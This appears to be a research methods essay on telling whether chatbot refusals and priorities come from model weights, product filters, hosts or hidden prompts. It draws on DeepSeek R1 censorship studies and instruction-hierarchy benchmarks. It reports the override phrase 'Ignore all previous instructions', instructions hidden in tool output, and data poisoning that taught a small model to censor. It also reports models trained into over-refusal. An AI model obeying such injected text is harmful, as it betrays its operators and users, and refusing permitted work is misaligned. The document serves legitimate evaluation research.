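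Changing one layer can also trigger another. Search results may contain words that trigger a classifier, which may then pass the conversation to a fallback model. The table would then show a large effect of search, even though a different model wrote some of the replies. A researcher should save the model name and stop reason with every reply, and count blocked and rerouted replies separately in each cell. Any filter that outsiders can't turn off is present in every cell, so the results apply only to the model with that filter on.

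## Running the weights outside the developer's product

Changing one layer at a time leaves the developer's filters in place, because outsiders can't switch them off. If the developer has published the weights, a researcher can avoid those filters by running the model on other machines. Only this access route lets the researcher both know the weights *w* and write the entire input *z*. Counting the replies that show X then gives a direct estimate of P(X | w, z), the rate on which any claim about a trained disposition depends.

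Downloaded weights also stay the same, while a hosted model can change under an unchanged name. And they let the researcher read the probability of each possible next *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. Suppose a refusal sentence consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_L. Its probability is

P(y₁ | w, z) × P(y₂ | w, z, y₁) × … × P(y_L | w, z, all earlier tokens)

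This works even for a sentence that would appear only once in ten thousand replies. But it covers only one wording, and a model can usually refuse in many others, so the researcher still has to collect and read replies.

### Checks before a local test

Someone who has "run DeepSeek R1 at home" may have run a different model. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. DeepSeek therefore also released six smaller *distilled* models, which are small models trained on the output of a larger one. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 samples. Anyone who tests one of these is testing a Qwen or Llama model with extra training, so the result may not hold for R1.

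Engineers can also save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, a technique called *quantization*. At four bits per weight, R1 would take up about 336 gigabytes. Quantization changes a model's replies somewhat, so a researcher who uses a quantized copy should record its precision and repeat some prompts at a higher precision.

Chat models come with a *chat template*, a small program that joins the system prompt and the messages into one text, with markers to show who wrote what. Some templates add a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none, so a test "without a system prompt" may actually have one. Researchers can check by printing the assembled text before the model receives it. The template can also affect how a reasoning model such as R1 begins its reasoning, which matters because R1's censored replies usually contain no reasoning.

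R1 is so large that many people run it on another company's machines. That company may add a system prompt or a filter, compress the weights, or change the settings without announcing it. A test run this way tests the host's version of R1, even if the tester calls it local.

The published weights may differ from those in the developer's own service, so a researcher who wants to apply results from a local copy to the API or the app has to show that the API or app runs the same model.

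### Testing whether a service runs the reference model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a service gives the same replies, with the same probabilities, as a *reference*, such as the published weights run on a trusted machine. The researcher sends the same prompts to both many times. If both are equally likely to give any particular reply, then replies from different sources should resemble each other as much as replies from the same source do.

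To measure resemblance, the test lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. Let *k* be the share of positions that match. The test statistic estimates a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the service − 2 × average *k* between them

Suppose the prompt is "Describe a piece of fruit in four words." The reference gives "a ripe red apple" and "a ripe red pear". The service gives "a soft green pear" and "a soft green apple". Within each source, the two replies match in three of four positions, so both averages are 0.75. Between the sources, the four possible pairs match in one, two, two and one positions, an average of 1.5 out of four, or 0.375. The MMD is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.375, or 0.75. For identical models, the expected value is zero.

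To check whether chance could produce such a result, the researcher repeatedly splits the pooled replies into two random groups and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. The four replies in the fruit example can form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't be lower than one in three, and a real test needs far more replies.

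In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected a compressed or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. It always detected the substitution of a different model, except between close relatives in the Llama family, which it told apart about 75% of the time. It also usually detected a model that had been given a little further training, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

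They then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights that Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four and two of Groq's four. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the replies. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

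A failed test doesn't identify the cause. Replies from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's replies also varied less than those from Meta's weights, so a different randomness setting could explain some of the difference without any change to the weights.

Passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The paper applied the test to three *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one provider's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave different replies from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions.

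This limit matters for research on censorship because a host could run exactly the right weights and add a filter that reacts only to Tiananmen Square. The service would still pass any test that used Wikipedia passages about banks. A researcher can run the test separately on neutral and sensitive prompts. If the service passes only on the neutral ones, a filter or a hidden instruction about the sensitive subjects is a likely cause.

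### Two opposite claims about DeepSeek R1

In early 2025, some people believed that R1's political censorship existed only in DeepSeek's app and disappeared when users ran the model themselves, while others believed that DeepSeek had built all of it into the weights.

The Fortune article that described the vanishing answer about Tiananmen Square also gave some support to the idea that local copies were free of censorship. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reported that a version running on a MacBook Pro would discuss the massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. This version also gave information about President Xi Jinping but declined to say whether he had done anything bad, although it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

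Meyer said the laptop ran a distilled model with eight billion weights. Of the six distilled models DeepSeek had released by then, the only one of that size was a version of Meta's Llama. Moving from the app to the laptop therefore changed the model as well as removing the filters, so the comparison can't show what the full R1 does without them.

Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of an article from the news site TechCrunch, called the censorship "baked-in" but, relying on an investigation by Wired, placed it in both the application and the training. TechCrunch also did a quick check and found clear censorship in what it described as a locally run version, available through Groq. But Groq is an outside host, and two of its Llama services had failed the test by Gao and colleagues a few months earlier. The finding may still be right, but TechCrunch would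 have needed to rule out Groq's own additions before attributing the refusals to the weights.

### What the weights do on their own

*R1dacted* reports much larger tests. The researchers began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, collected by the news organization China Digital Times. They used these to define 96 sensitive categories and gathered related questions from GPT-4o, Reddit and Twitter. They then removed every question that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe.

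That last step matters because a model may refuse a prompt about China for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. The researchers had first tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful. Anyone who gave that set only to Chinese models could have mistaken ordinary safety training for political censorship.

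They kept the roughly 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored. They counted a reply as censored if R1 skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or gave a template-like answer that praised China. The next table shows how other models, and R1 in other languages, responded to the same questions.

| Model | Censored replies |
|---|---|
| R1, original English prompts | 100%, because the researchers selected them for this |
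| R1, prompts in Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1, prompts in Korean | 81.34% |
| R1, prompts in Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3, through Microsoft's Azure | 13.4% |
| Six distilled versions of R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 0.13%, clear refusals only |

The 100% results from how the prompts were selected, so it doesn't estimate how often R1 censors political questions. The selection also makes every other model look less censored by comparison, since nobody chose prompts that V3 or QwQ would censor. To measure how often R1 censors such questions, the researchers wrote 30 new ones for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 categories, including every question in 66 of them. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign of the late 1950s.

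The distilled models explain the result on Meyer's laptop. The eight-billion-weight version censored only about 25 of the 10,030 prompts, so a handful of questions would rarely reveal any censorship. Someone who tried it at home could accurately report that it discussed Tiananmen Square but wrongly conclude that R1 would too.

The main text of *R1dacted* describes R1 as locally deployed but doesn't name the machines or the host that ran it. That description alone doesn't rule out the possibility that a host's filter affected the results. The distilled models help to rule this out, because the researchers ran them on their own processors. In one of the rare refusals, a distilled model wrote that it was "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses", the same sentence R1 used. DeepSeek's filters could not have inserted that sentence into a reply on the researchers' machines,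 so the distilled model must have learned it.

Ablove and colleagues also found the sentence in DeepSeek's web service, where it appeared 36 times in replies from V3, always with identical wording. They classed these replies as refusals by the model, partly because questions that drew such refusals did so in only about three of five attempts on average. The sentence's presence in a local model confirms their reading, so the rule that treats repeated wording as a sign of a filter would have mislabeled all 36 as canned.

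### What DeepSeek's service adds

Tests of R1's weights show that some of the censorship persists outside DeepSeek's app. The app also censored R1 itself by withdrawing answers the model had already begun, which the weights can't do.

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues measured how often five Chinese services block answers. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship and asked each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 prompts. They sent each prompt five times, with search available throughout. The following table shows how many of the 240 prompts each service blocked at least once.

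| Service | Prompts blocked at least once | Where the service can block |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 186 | Input, before and after search results arrive, output |
| Kimi | 117 | Input, after search, output |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Input, after search, output |
| Qwen | 62 | Input, output |
| Doubao | 14 | Input, output |

DeepSeek's service blocked 230 of 1,200 attempts, and 62% of those blocks came after the answer had begun. V3 refused in its own words 36 times, so the filters account for about 86% of the combined total. That figure is for V3 in a web service, but R1 censors far more by itself, so the filters would probably account for a smaller share of its total.

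The filters also differed in consistency. In DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, the input filter stopped a question all five times if it stopped it once. Output filters were much less consistent because they react to what the model happens to write. Across all five services, an output filter blocked a prompt at least once in 349 cases, but on every attempt in only 29. One of the 29 was "Who is the leader of China?" on DeepSeek, where the answer reliably contains Xi's name.

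Alibaba's QwQ-32B fits the popular belief about R1 most closely. It clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but *R1dacted* reports that Alibaba's web chat was much stricter with the same model. Most of the overt refusals in the web chat therefore seem to come from the product layers. The share of refusals that comes from the weights rather than the filters can differ greatly between Chinese models.

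Even for R1, the app was not more restrictive than the weights at every step. When Meyer asked the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 began writing about the massacre. *R1dacted* gives almost the same question as an example, which R1 refused immediately when run outside the app. The difference could be chance, since neither source reports repeating the question. The app might also have added a hidden prompt or search results that made R1 more willing to answer, before a filter withdrew the text.

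### An unresolved difference between R1's API and its weights

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. Four requests returned DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" error and eight returned an empty reply. For the other 634, R1 wrote reasoning that mentioned at least one of the topic's keywords.

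This is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, where R1 skipped its reasoning for nearly all the Chinese prompts. The high censorship rates in *R1dacted* come from R1 itself, and R1's distilled versions censored almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that *R1dacted* found more censorship because it used distilled models, which they say may have had stricter moderation.

The wording of the prompts is a more plausible cause. Qiu and colleagues asked for a comment on a topic, while *R1dacted* used direct questions. When *R1dacted* had R1 summarize or translate the censored articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, it found no censorship. R1 may have learned to avoid certain questions without learning to avoid the subjects in every task, so a claim about its trained behavior has to specify the task.

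The gap could also arise because DeepSeek's API starts R1's reasoning in a different way or runs slightly different weights. To separate these explanations, a researcher could send both sets of prompts to the API and to a local copy of the full model. If the API and the local copy give similar results on each set, the wording of the prompts explains the gap. If their results differ, the API is adding or changing something, and the test by Gao and colleagues could show whether the difference extends to neutral prompts.

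All of these results come from the first half of 2025 or earlier. They describe R1, V3 and QwQ, and may not hold for later models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, noted earlier for its sycophancy gap.

### Slanted and incomplete answers

In the *R1dacted* set, 97.3% of R1's censored replies were template-like answers and 2.7% were explicit refusals. V3 showed the same pattern, with 1,296 template answers and 48 refusals. A researcher who searched R1's replies only for refusals would have found about 270 censored replies and missed almost 9,800.

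A filter is an unlikely cause of these answers, because filters do not normally respond to a question about Taiwan with a paragraph that follows the Chinese government's position. In an app, a hidden prompt or one-sided search results could lead a model to write such a paragraph. If a local copy writes one with neither present, the cause has to be the weights.

Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* passes on one user's account that DeepSeek repeated propaganda lines even when it ran locally. The account fits the findings about R1 but adds little to them, because it is secondhand and comes from a single user.

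A slant can also appear in only some answers to the same question. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen's web service five times, in Simplified Chinese, why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed. Four answers mentioned the official account and reports of an extramarital affair. According to the fifth, he had not been dismissed and the change was a normal rotation of personnel. Someone who asked once would probably have concluded that Qwen answers the question openly.

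Omissions are harder to measure than refusals. Qiu and colleagues found 72 answers that contained none of the topic's keywords, although R1's reasoning had used them. Some of these answers were plainly irrelevant to the prompt, but the measure would also count a good answer that described the topic in other words. None of the 20 neutral topics in their comparison group produced such an answer, but a group that small would produce none nearly one time in ten even if neutral topics had the same rate as the others, about 11%. Their comparison of how many keywords each answer kept gives stronger evidence, with significant differences for both specific events and general subjects.

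They also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. For dozens of topics, words such as "government" and "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. But V3 is a different model, and it was responding to the reasoning as if a user had sent it. In both groups of topics, the word most often missing from R1's answers was one meaning "comment" or "review", followed by "dimension". This suggests that V3 was sometimes reviewing the text it had received. The missing words therefore reflect differences between the models and their tasks, as well as any suppression.

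A better test starts with a list of facts that a full answer should contain. For Tiananmen Square, these could include the date, the protesters' demands, the army's use of force and the dispute over the number of deaths. The researcher asks a local copy the question many times and counts how often each fact appears, then does the same with models from other companies and with comparable events in other countries. If R1 leaves out deaths only when the Chinese government was responsible, the pattern is political, but if it leaves them out for every event, it may just write short answers. The same list can also be used on the app to distinguish an answer that a filter cut off from one that finished but left out facts.

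Researchers have also bypassed or trained away most of R1's censorship, which suggests that much of the missing information is still in the weights.

### Why the weights can't reveal the developer's purpose

A local test can show that the weights produce a refusal, but not how they came to do so. DeepSeek might have deliberately trained R1 to avoid a subject. R1 might instead have picked up the official position from Chinese news and government text in its training data, or learned to refuse from another model's answers in that data.

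A training experiment in *R1dacted* shows that a model can learn to censor a topic from a few examples. The researchers added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training samples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan when the mixture included ten censored answers, and 95.5% when it included 30. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed.

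A few dozen examples could get into a training set by accident or by a developer's choice, and the resulting weights would look the same. The experiment also showed that censorship spread from Taiwan to other political subjects, so a model may refuse questions that its developer never meant to restrict. Similarly, R1's rates could be lower in Korean and Farsi because a habit it learned mostly in Chinese and English carried over only in part. Errors in the machine translation could also have contributed.

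DeepSeek built its distilled models on models from Alibaba and Meta, but one of the distilled models refused in R1's exact words, a clear case of copying. We can trace the refusal to R1 only because DeepSeek disclosed where the models came from. Without that information, someone testing the Llama version might have blamed Meta.

If a developer also publishes the *base model*, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant, a researcher can narrow down when in training a behavior arose. If the base model discusses Tiananmen Square freely and the chat model doesn't, the difference probably came from the later training, but the comparison wouldn't show whether anyone intended it.

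Evidence about a developer's intentions has to come from outside the weights. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", as Ablove and colleagues note, which gives every company in their study a motive to censor. But a company can meet that requirement through training, filters or both. DeepSeek has published a review prompt for its filter that explicitly calls for compliance with local policies. R1's weights contain no such statement of purpose, so a local test can show at most that DeepSeek released a model that behaves this way.

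## Testing whose instructions the model puts first

Even if a local test traces a refusal to the model's weights, the refusal isn't evidence of a trained priority order, meaning a learned ranking of instructions from different parties. DeepSeek's R1, for example, refused questions about Tiananmen Square when no operator or user had told it to avoid the subject. It may avoid the subject whoever asks, so the refusal doesn't show whose instruction R1 would follow if two parties disagreed.

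If an operator's system prompt says R1 may discuss the massacre and R1 still refuses, the result is also ambiguous. R1 may rank a rule from DeepSeek above the operator's permission, or its habit of refusing may be too strong for any permission to change. It would be more informative if R1 refused less often when the operator gave permission than when the user gave it in the same words.

Grok followed its hidden prompt in 2025, which shows that it would follow an operator, but xAI didn't publish how often Grok would have followed the same instructions from a user. To test whose instructions a model puts first, a researcher has to give it two conflicting instructions, one from the operator and one from the user, and then swap them.

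### A conflict over a harmless task

The test works best with a task that no developer has a reason to restrict. Filters and the model's own reluctance will then rarely interfere, so an instruction can change the response. The researcher needs to write both the system prompt and the user's message, which requires the API or a local copy of the model.

In the following example, the two instructions are "Translate 'good morning' into French" and "Do not translate anything into French." All four conditions begin with the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and each has 100 new conversations. The results are invented.

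| Condition | Added to the system prompt | User's message | Replies without the translation (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing | The request | 4 |
| Operator restricts | The restriction | The request | 91 |
| User restricts | Nothing | The restriction, then the request | 22 |
| Sources swapped | The request | The restriction | 12 |

The restriction raises the number of refusals from 4 to 22 when it comes from the user, and to 91 when it comes from the operator. The effect of the source is the difference between the last two rates:

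0.91 − 0.22 = 0.69, or 69 percentage points

With 100 independent trials in each condition, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.050

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 59 to 79 points. It covers only chance variation between runs of these exact prompts, so a different task or wording could give a result outside it.

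Swapping the operator's and user's instructions checks whether the model just prefers one of the two instructions. A model that always favored restrictions would withhold the translation even when the operator asked for it. This one withholds it only 12 times out of 100, so it follows the system prompt 88 times out of 100 when the prompt contains the request and 91 times when it contains the restriction, as a model that ranks the operator above the user would.

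Suppose the developer's app fails to translate the phrase in 63% of attempts. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model or a product layer is responsible, or whether the model follows an operator's instructions more often than a user's.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind on eight models with published weights. The test used 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as "reply in English" and "reply in Spanish", and repeated each pair with the two instructions swapped. With 50 tasks and several wordings, this came to 114,800 prompts per model. When only one instruction was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time, so failures when instructions conflicted were rarely due to lack of ability.

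Their measure, the *System Authority Delta*, is how often a model follows the system prompt's instruction over the user's conflicting one, minus how often it follows the same instruction when it comes first in a single user message that contains both. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored +45 points and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored +20. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored −15, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B scored −26 and −29. The Llama models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was at the start of the user's message.

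A model may have an internal record of a conflict between instructions even when it fails to follow the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity, and it predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the instructions and their wording reached 80%. By directly adjusting the model's internal activity, they raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. They tried this on only one model, and it requires access to the weights.

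### Scoring the replies

A program can score the translation test by looking for "bonjour" in the reply. This is usually safer than using a judge model, because the judge's own training affects whether it favors the system prompt or the user. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judge models, reports that they tend to give higher ratings to replies that follow the user and violate the system prompt. On a set of examples where such conflicts were frequent, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

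Simple programs make mistakes too. A program that searches for a word can misclassify a reply like "I can't tell you that it's 'bonjour'", which contains the word but is meant as a refusal. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had one program that tested whether a reply was in the present tense by checking for past-tense verbs, so it accepted the future tense as present. They revised 19 of their 41 scoring programs after reading samples of the replies.

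### Ruling out position, wording and hidden text

The user's message comes after the system prompt, so a model that follows the most recent instruction will appear to rank the user first. The translation example therefore puts the restriction before the request, whether the restriction comes from the operator or the user. If the model just followed the later instruction, it would translate at about the same rate in both conditions. The System Authority Delta controls for order in the same way, so recency alone can't explain the negative results for Llama.

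A model may also prefer certain instructions no matter who gives them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models and found that the models strongly preferred some types of constraint regardless of their assigned priority. A researcher who tested only one pair of instructions might mistake such a preference for a ranking of sources. Testing many pairs and swapping which source gives which instruction reduces this risk.

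Where text appears in a prompt can affect a model's answer even when no instructions conflict. *Position is Power* tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by telling them what kind of person they were talking to and asking them to describe 50 demographic groups. In five of the models, how negative a group's description was depended more on the audience when the audience was named in the system prompt than when it was named in the user's message. In GPT-4o mini there was almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, accused centrists of preserving economic inequality when told in the system prompt that the user was a socialist, but described them neutrally when told the same thing in the user's message.

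However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. That extra instruction may account for some of the difference in results. A priority test should therefore use the same sentence in both places.

A model may also have learned to obey text near the beginning of its input, wherever that text comes from. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained a Llama model to treat the system prompt as instructions and the user's message as material to work on. The training appeared to succeed. But when they put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, the model's success rate in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. In a similar test,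 the same kind of sentences lowered the success rate much less when they came after the instruction.

In the translation example, the researcher could add several neutral sentences before the operator's restriction. If refusals fell from 91 to near 22, they would depend heavily on the restriction's position. If they stayed near 91, position would be a much weaker explanation.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* also shows why a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model puts the operator's instructions first. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach a priority order, then gave it rules along with an instruction to ignore them. The model refused 99.8% of requests when that instruction came from the user, and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, where the operator was entitled to change the rules. Before the training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The model had probably learned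 to resist a familiar type of sentence, whoever wrote it.

Small changes in wording can produce large differences even when the model's weights and the source of the instructions stay the same. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override the system prompt's rules raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, and raised one Qwen 3 model's compliance from 33.1% to 70.6%. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, adding "Ignore all previous instructions" to the user's message reduced the system prompt's success rate to 2% or less for both Llama models but had no comparable effect on Gemma-4-31B.

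The language of an instruction can also affect whether a model puts it first. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) divided each model's score when instructions conflicted by its score when they didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this ratio averaged 71% when the higher-priority instruction was in English and 56% when it was in Chinese. Qwen3-30B did best with Chinese, at 25%, compared with about 20% for each of the other languages. Testing only in English could therefore misrepresent how a model treats operators who write in another language.

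The provider may also add text above the operator's system prompt, as xAI does with its prefix prompts. Such text could have a large effect on the model's behavior. McCauley and colleagues tested whether Grok 4.20 would follow instructions hidden in tool output, such as a web page or email it had opened for the user. Grok kept to the user's requirements 31.0% of the time with no warning in the system prompt and 88.9% of the time with a detailed one. If a provider added a similar warning that a researcher couldn't see, the researcher could mistake its effect for that of training.

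If the weights are public, a researcher can remove this uncertainty by running the model locally and printing the complete input. The printout may also show that the model has no separate place for a system prompt. Gemma 3's chat template, for example, adds the operator's text to the user's message, which may be why Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a source effect of only 2 points for Gemma-3-27B.

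Through the API, a researcher can write as an operator and as a user, but usually not as the developer. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own messages above those from the companies that use its API, and *Position is Power* notes that outsiders can't read or change such developer-level prompts. A conflict test through the API can therefore check whether the model ranks the operator above the user, but it can't directly test whether the model ranks the developer above both.

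### What recent benchmarks show

McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. Most of the conflicts involved harmless requests, so that the results would depend less on general safety training. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-priority instruction.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
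|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 (Z.ai) | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 73.9% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When nothing conflicted with the system prompt, the average score was 96.6%, so most of the failures seem to come from the conflict. The models differ widely, and a model that scores well when users contradict the system prompt may still score badly when a tool's output does. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over users' instructions almost as often as Gemma 4 31B did, but was far more likely to follow instructions hidden in a tool's output.

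These scores correspond to the 91% in the translation example, not to the 69-point source effect. *IH-Benchmark* doesn't measure how often the model would put the same rule first if the user had given it, so some of a high score may reflect a general willingness to obey restrictions. The benchmark limits this problem by including rules that require a particular action or content, which a model can't satisfy by refusing.

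Compliance also varied widely by type of rule, which the averages don't show. Across all 32 configurations, models obeyed a ban on disparaging remarks 96.4% of the time and a ban on using any tools 53.2% of the time, although both bans came from the system prompt. A model doesn't seem to follow the operator equally on every rule.

Some failures may have nothing to do with whose instruction the model put first. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 88.6% when the system prompt contained a strengthened rule, but 41.1% when the prompt also prescribed how to refuse. To pass the second test, the model had to both follow the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so in many of the failed cases it may have followed the rule but refused in its own words.

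The test by Moon and colleagues covers 13 models and includes conflicts over translation, personas and access codes as well as format. When a conflict was added, GPT-5 kept 96% to 98% of its score, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B kept 47% to 55%, and Qwen3-30B kept 20% to 25%, depending on the language of the higher-priority instruction. These averages include conflicts with tools as well as users. The Llama results here and in the test by Balp-Straffon and colleagues are for models that Meta released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about its current assistant.

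A benchmark on instruction priority may not test the priorities a model learned in training. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put conflicting instructions in the same message, labeled them with up to 12 levels of privilege, and stated in the prompt which level should win. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% of tasks fully correct, ahead of Qwen3.5-397B (34.1%), Kimi K2.5 (32.7%) and Grok 4.20 (31.7%). These scores measure how well a model applies a stated ranking, not whether it has learned to put operators above users.

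In *IHEval* (2025), an earlier set of nine tasks scored by programs, mainstream models had difficulty recognizing which instruction had priority. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Mu, Lu and colleagues reported uneven improvements in reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Because the tasks and scoring rules differ, a higher score on a 2026 benchmark than on one from 2025 isn't evidence that models have improved.

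### When a prompt rule becomes part of training

Developers can also write a rule into a prompt first and train it into the model later. xAI announced such a plan for Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. One might object that separating prompts from training has little point if the boundary moves with each release.

The boundary between trained behavior and product rules moves between releases, so a claim about training has to name the release. The distinction still matters to operators who use the API. They don't get a rule that exists only in the app's prompt, but they do get one trained into the weights, and they may have to work against it, perhaps without knowing it exists.

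Running the old and new models with the same prompt can reveal such a move, as with Claude's rule on song lyrics. The move may also spoil a priority test. If the developer in the translation example trained the next model not to translate into French, refusals with no restriction might rise from 4 to 90 out of 100. A restriction could then add at most ten refusals, so the researcher would need another harmless task.

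Training can change the priority order. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training tasks that OpenAI designed to strengthen this order. Training GPT-5-Mini on them raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. A result for one version of GPT-5-Mini may therefore be wrong for the next.

Guo and colleagues also warn that a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning the intended ranking. Such a model would do well whenever the operator's instruction was a restriction, but badly if the sources were swapped and the user forbade something the operator asked for.

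Developers may also train models on conflicts similar to those researchers use in tests. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to produce training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions, with programs that carry out both. A model trained on similar tasks may score high on a test but do worse on other kinds of conflict. Researchers can guard against this by writing new tasks for each release and repeating some old ones for comparison.

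### What to report and what to claim

Because results depend on the release, the route and the wording, a published test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

- the access route, including any outside host and, for a chat product, the type of account
- the date of the test and the model name returned with the replies
- the full system prompt and user messages, in the original language, and any text the provider is known to add
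- the tools, search and memory that were available, and the settings for randomness and reasoning
- the number of trials in each condition, with blocks, model-written refusals, other replies and missing replies counted separately
- the scoring rule and the results of any check by hand

The next table lists the strongest claim each kind of result can support, assuming enough trials to rule out chance.

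| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Refusals in a chat product | The product refused these requests at this rate on this date |
| A gap between the app and the API | The weights, settings, input or filters differ between the two |
| A change in behavior after changing one layer | That layer affects this model's behavior with the other layers as they were |
| Refusals by a local copy with no system prompt | These weights tend to refuse these questions |
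| The system prompt wins a conflict with the user | The model followed the operator in this conflict, though perhaps not because of the source |
| The system prompt also wins with the sources swapped, and the rule is weaker when it comes from the user, across many tasks and wordings | This release tends to rank the operator above the user on tasks of this kind |

For the invented translation example, a careful statement would be: "Through the developer's API on October 5, 2026, with search off, the model withheld a French translation in 91 of 100 trials when the system prompt forbade it and in 22 of 100 when the user forbade it. No filter blocked a request." A claim that the model generally puts operators' instructions first would need similar results from other tasks and wordings.

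## Published analyses that assigned behavior to the wrong layer

Some well-known claims about chatbots are stronger than their tests support. Reports have presented API results as findings about an app, or a filter's block as a quirk of the model. In the cases below, a claim counts as an error only if later evidence contradicts it. Otherwise, if the test couldn't rule out another layer as the cause, the claim is unproven and may still be right.

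### From the API to the product

On January 25, 2024, more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists met at Columbia University to rate AI answers to questions voters might ask. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, organized the meeting. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that majorities of the rating teams judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. None of the five models produced the correct answer that Texas doesn't let voters wear a MAGA hat at the polls.

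According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, software sent these 26 questions to five APIs, so the participants didn't type them into consumer chatbots. The software reached GPT-4 and Claude 2 through their developers, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral through the hosting company Deep Infra, and Google's Gemini Pro through OpenRouter.

The press described the results differently. Burke (2024) wrote in the Associated Press story *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* that "popular chatbots" were generating false information that threatened to disenfranchise voters. The same story, published by PBS as *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, reported that "four of the five chatbots tested" gave wrong information about registering to vote in Nevada.

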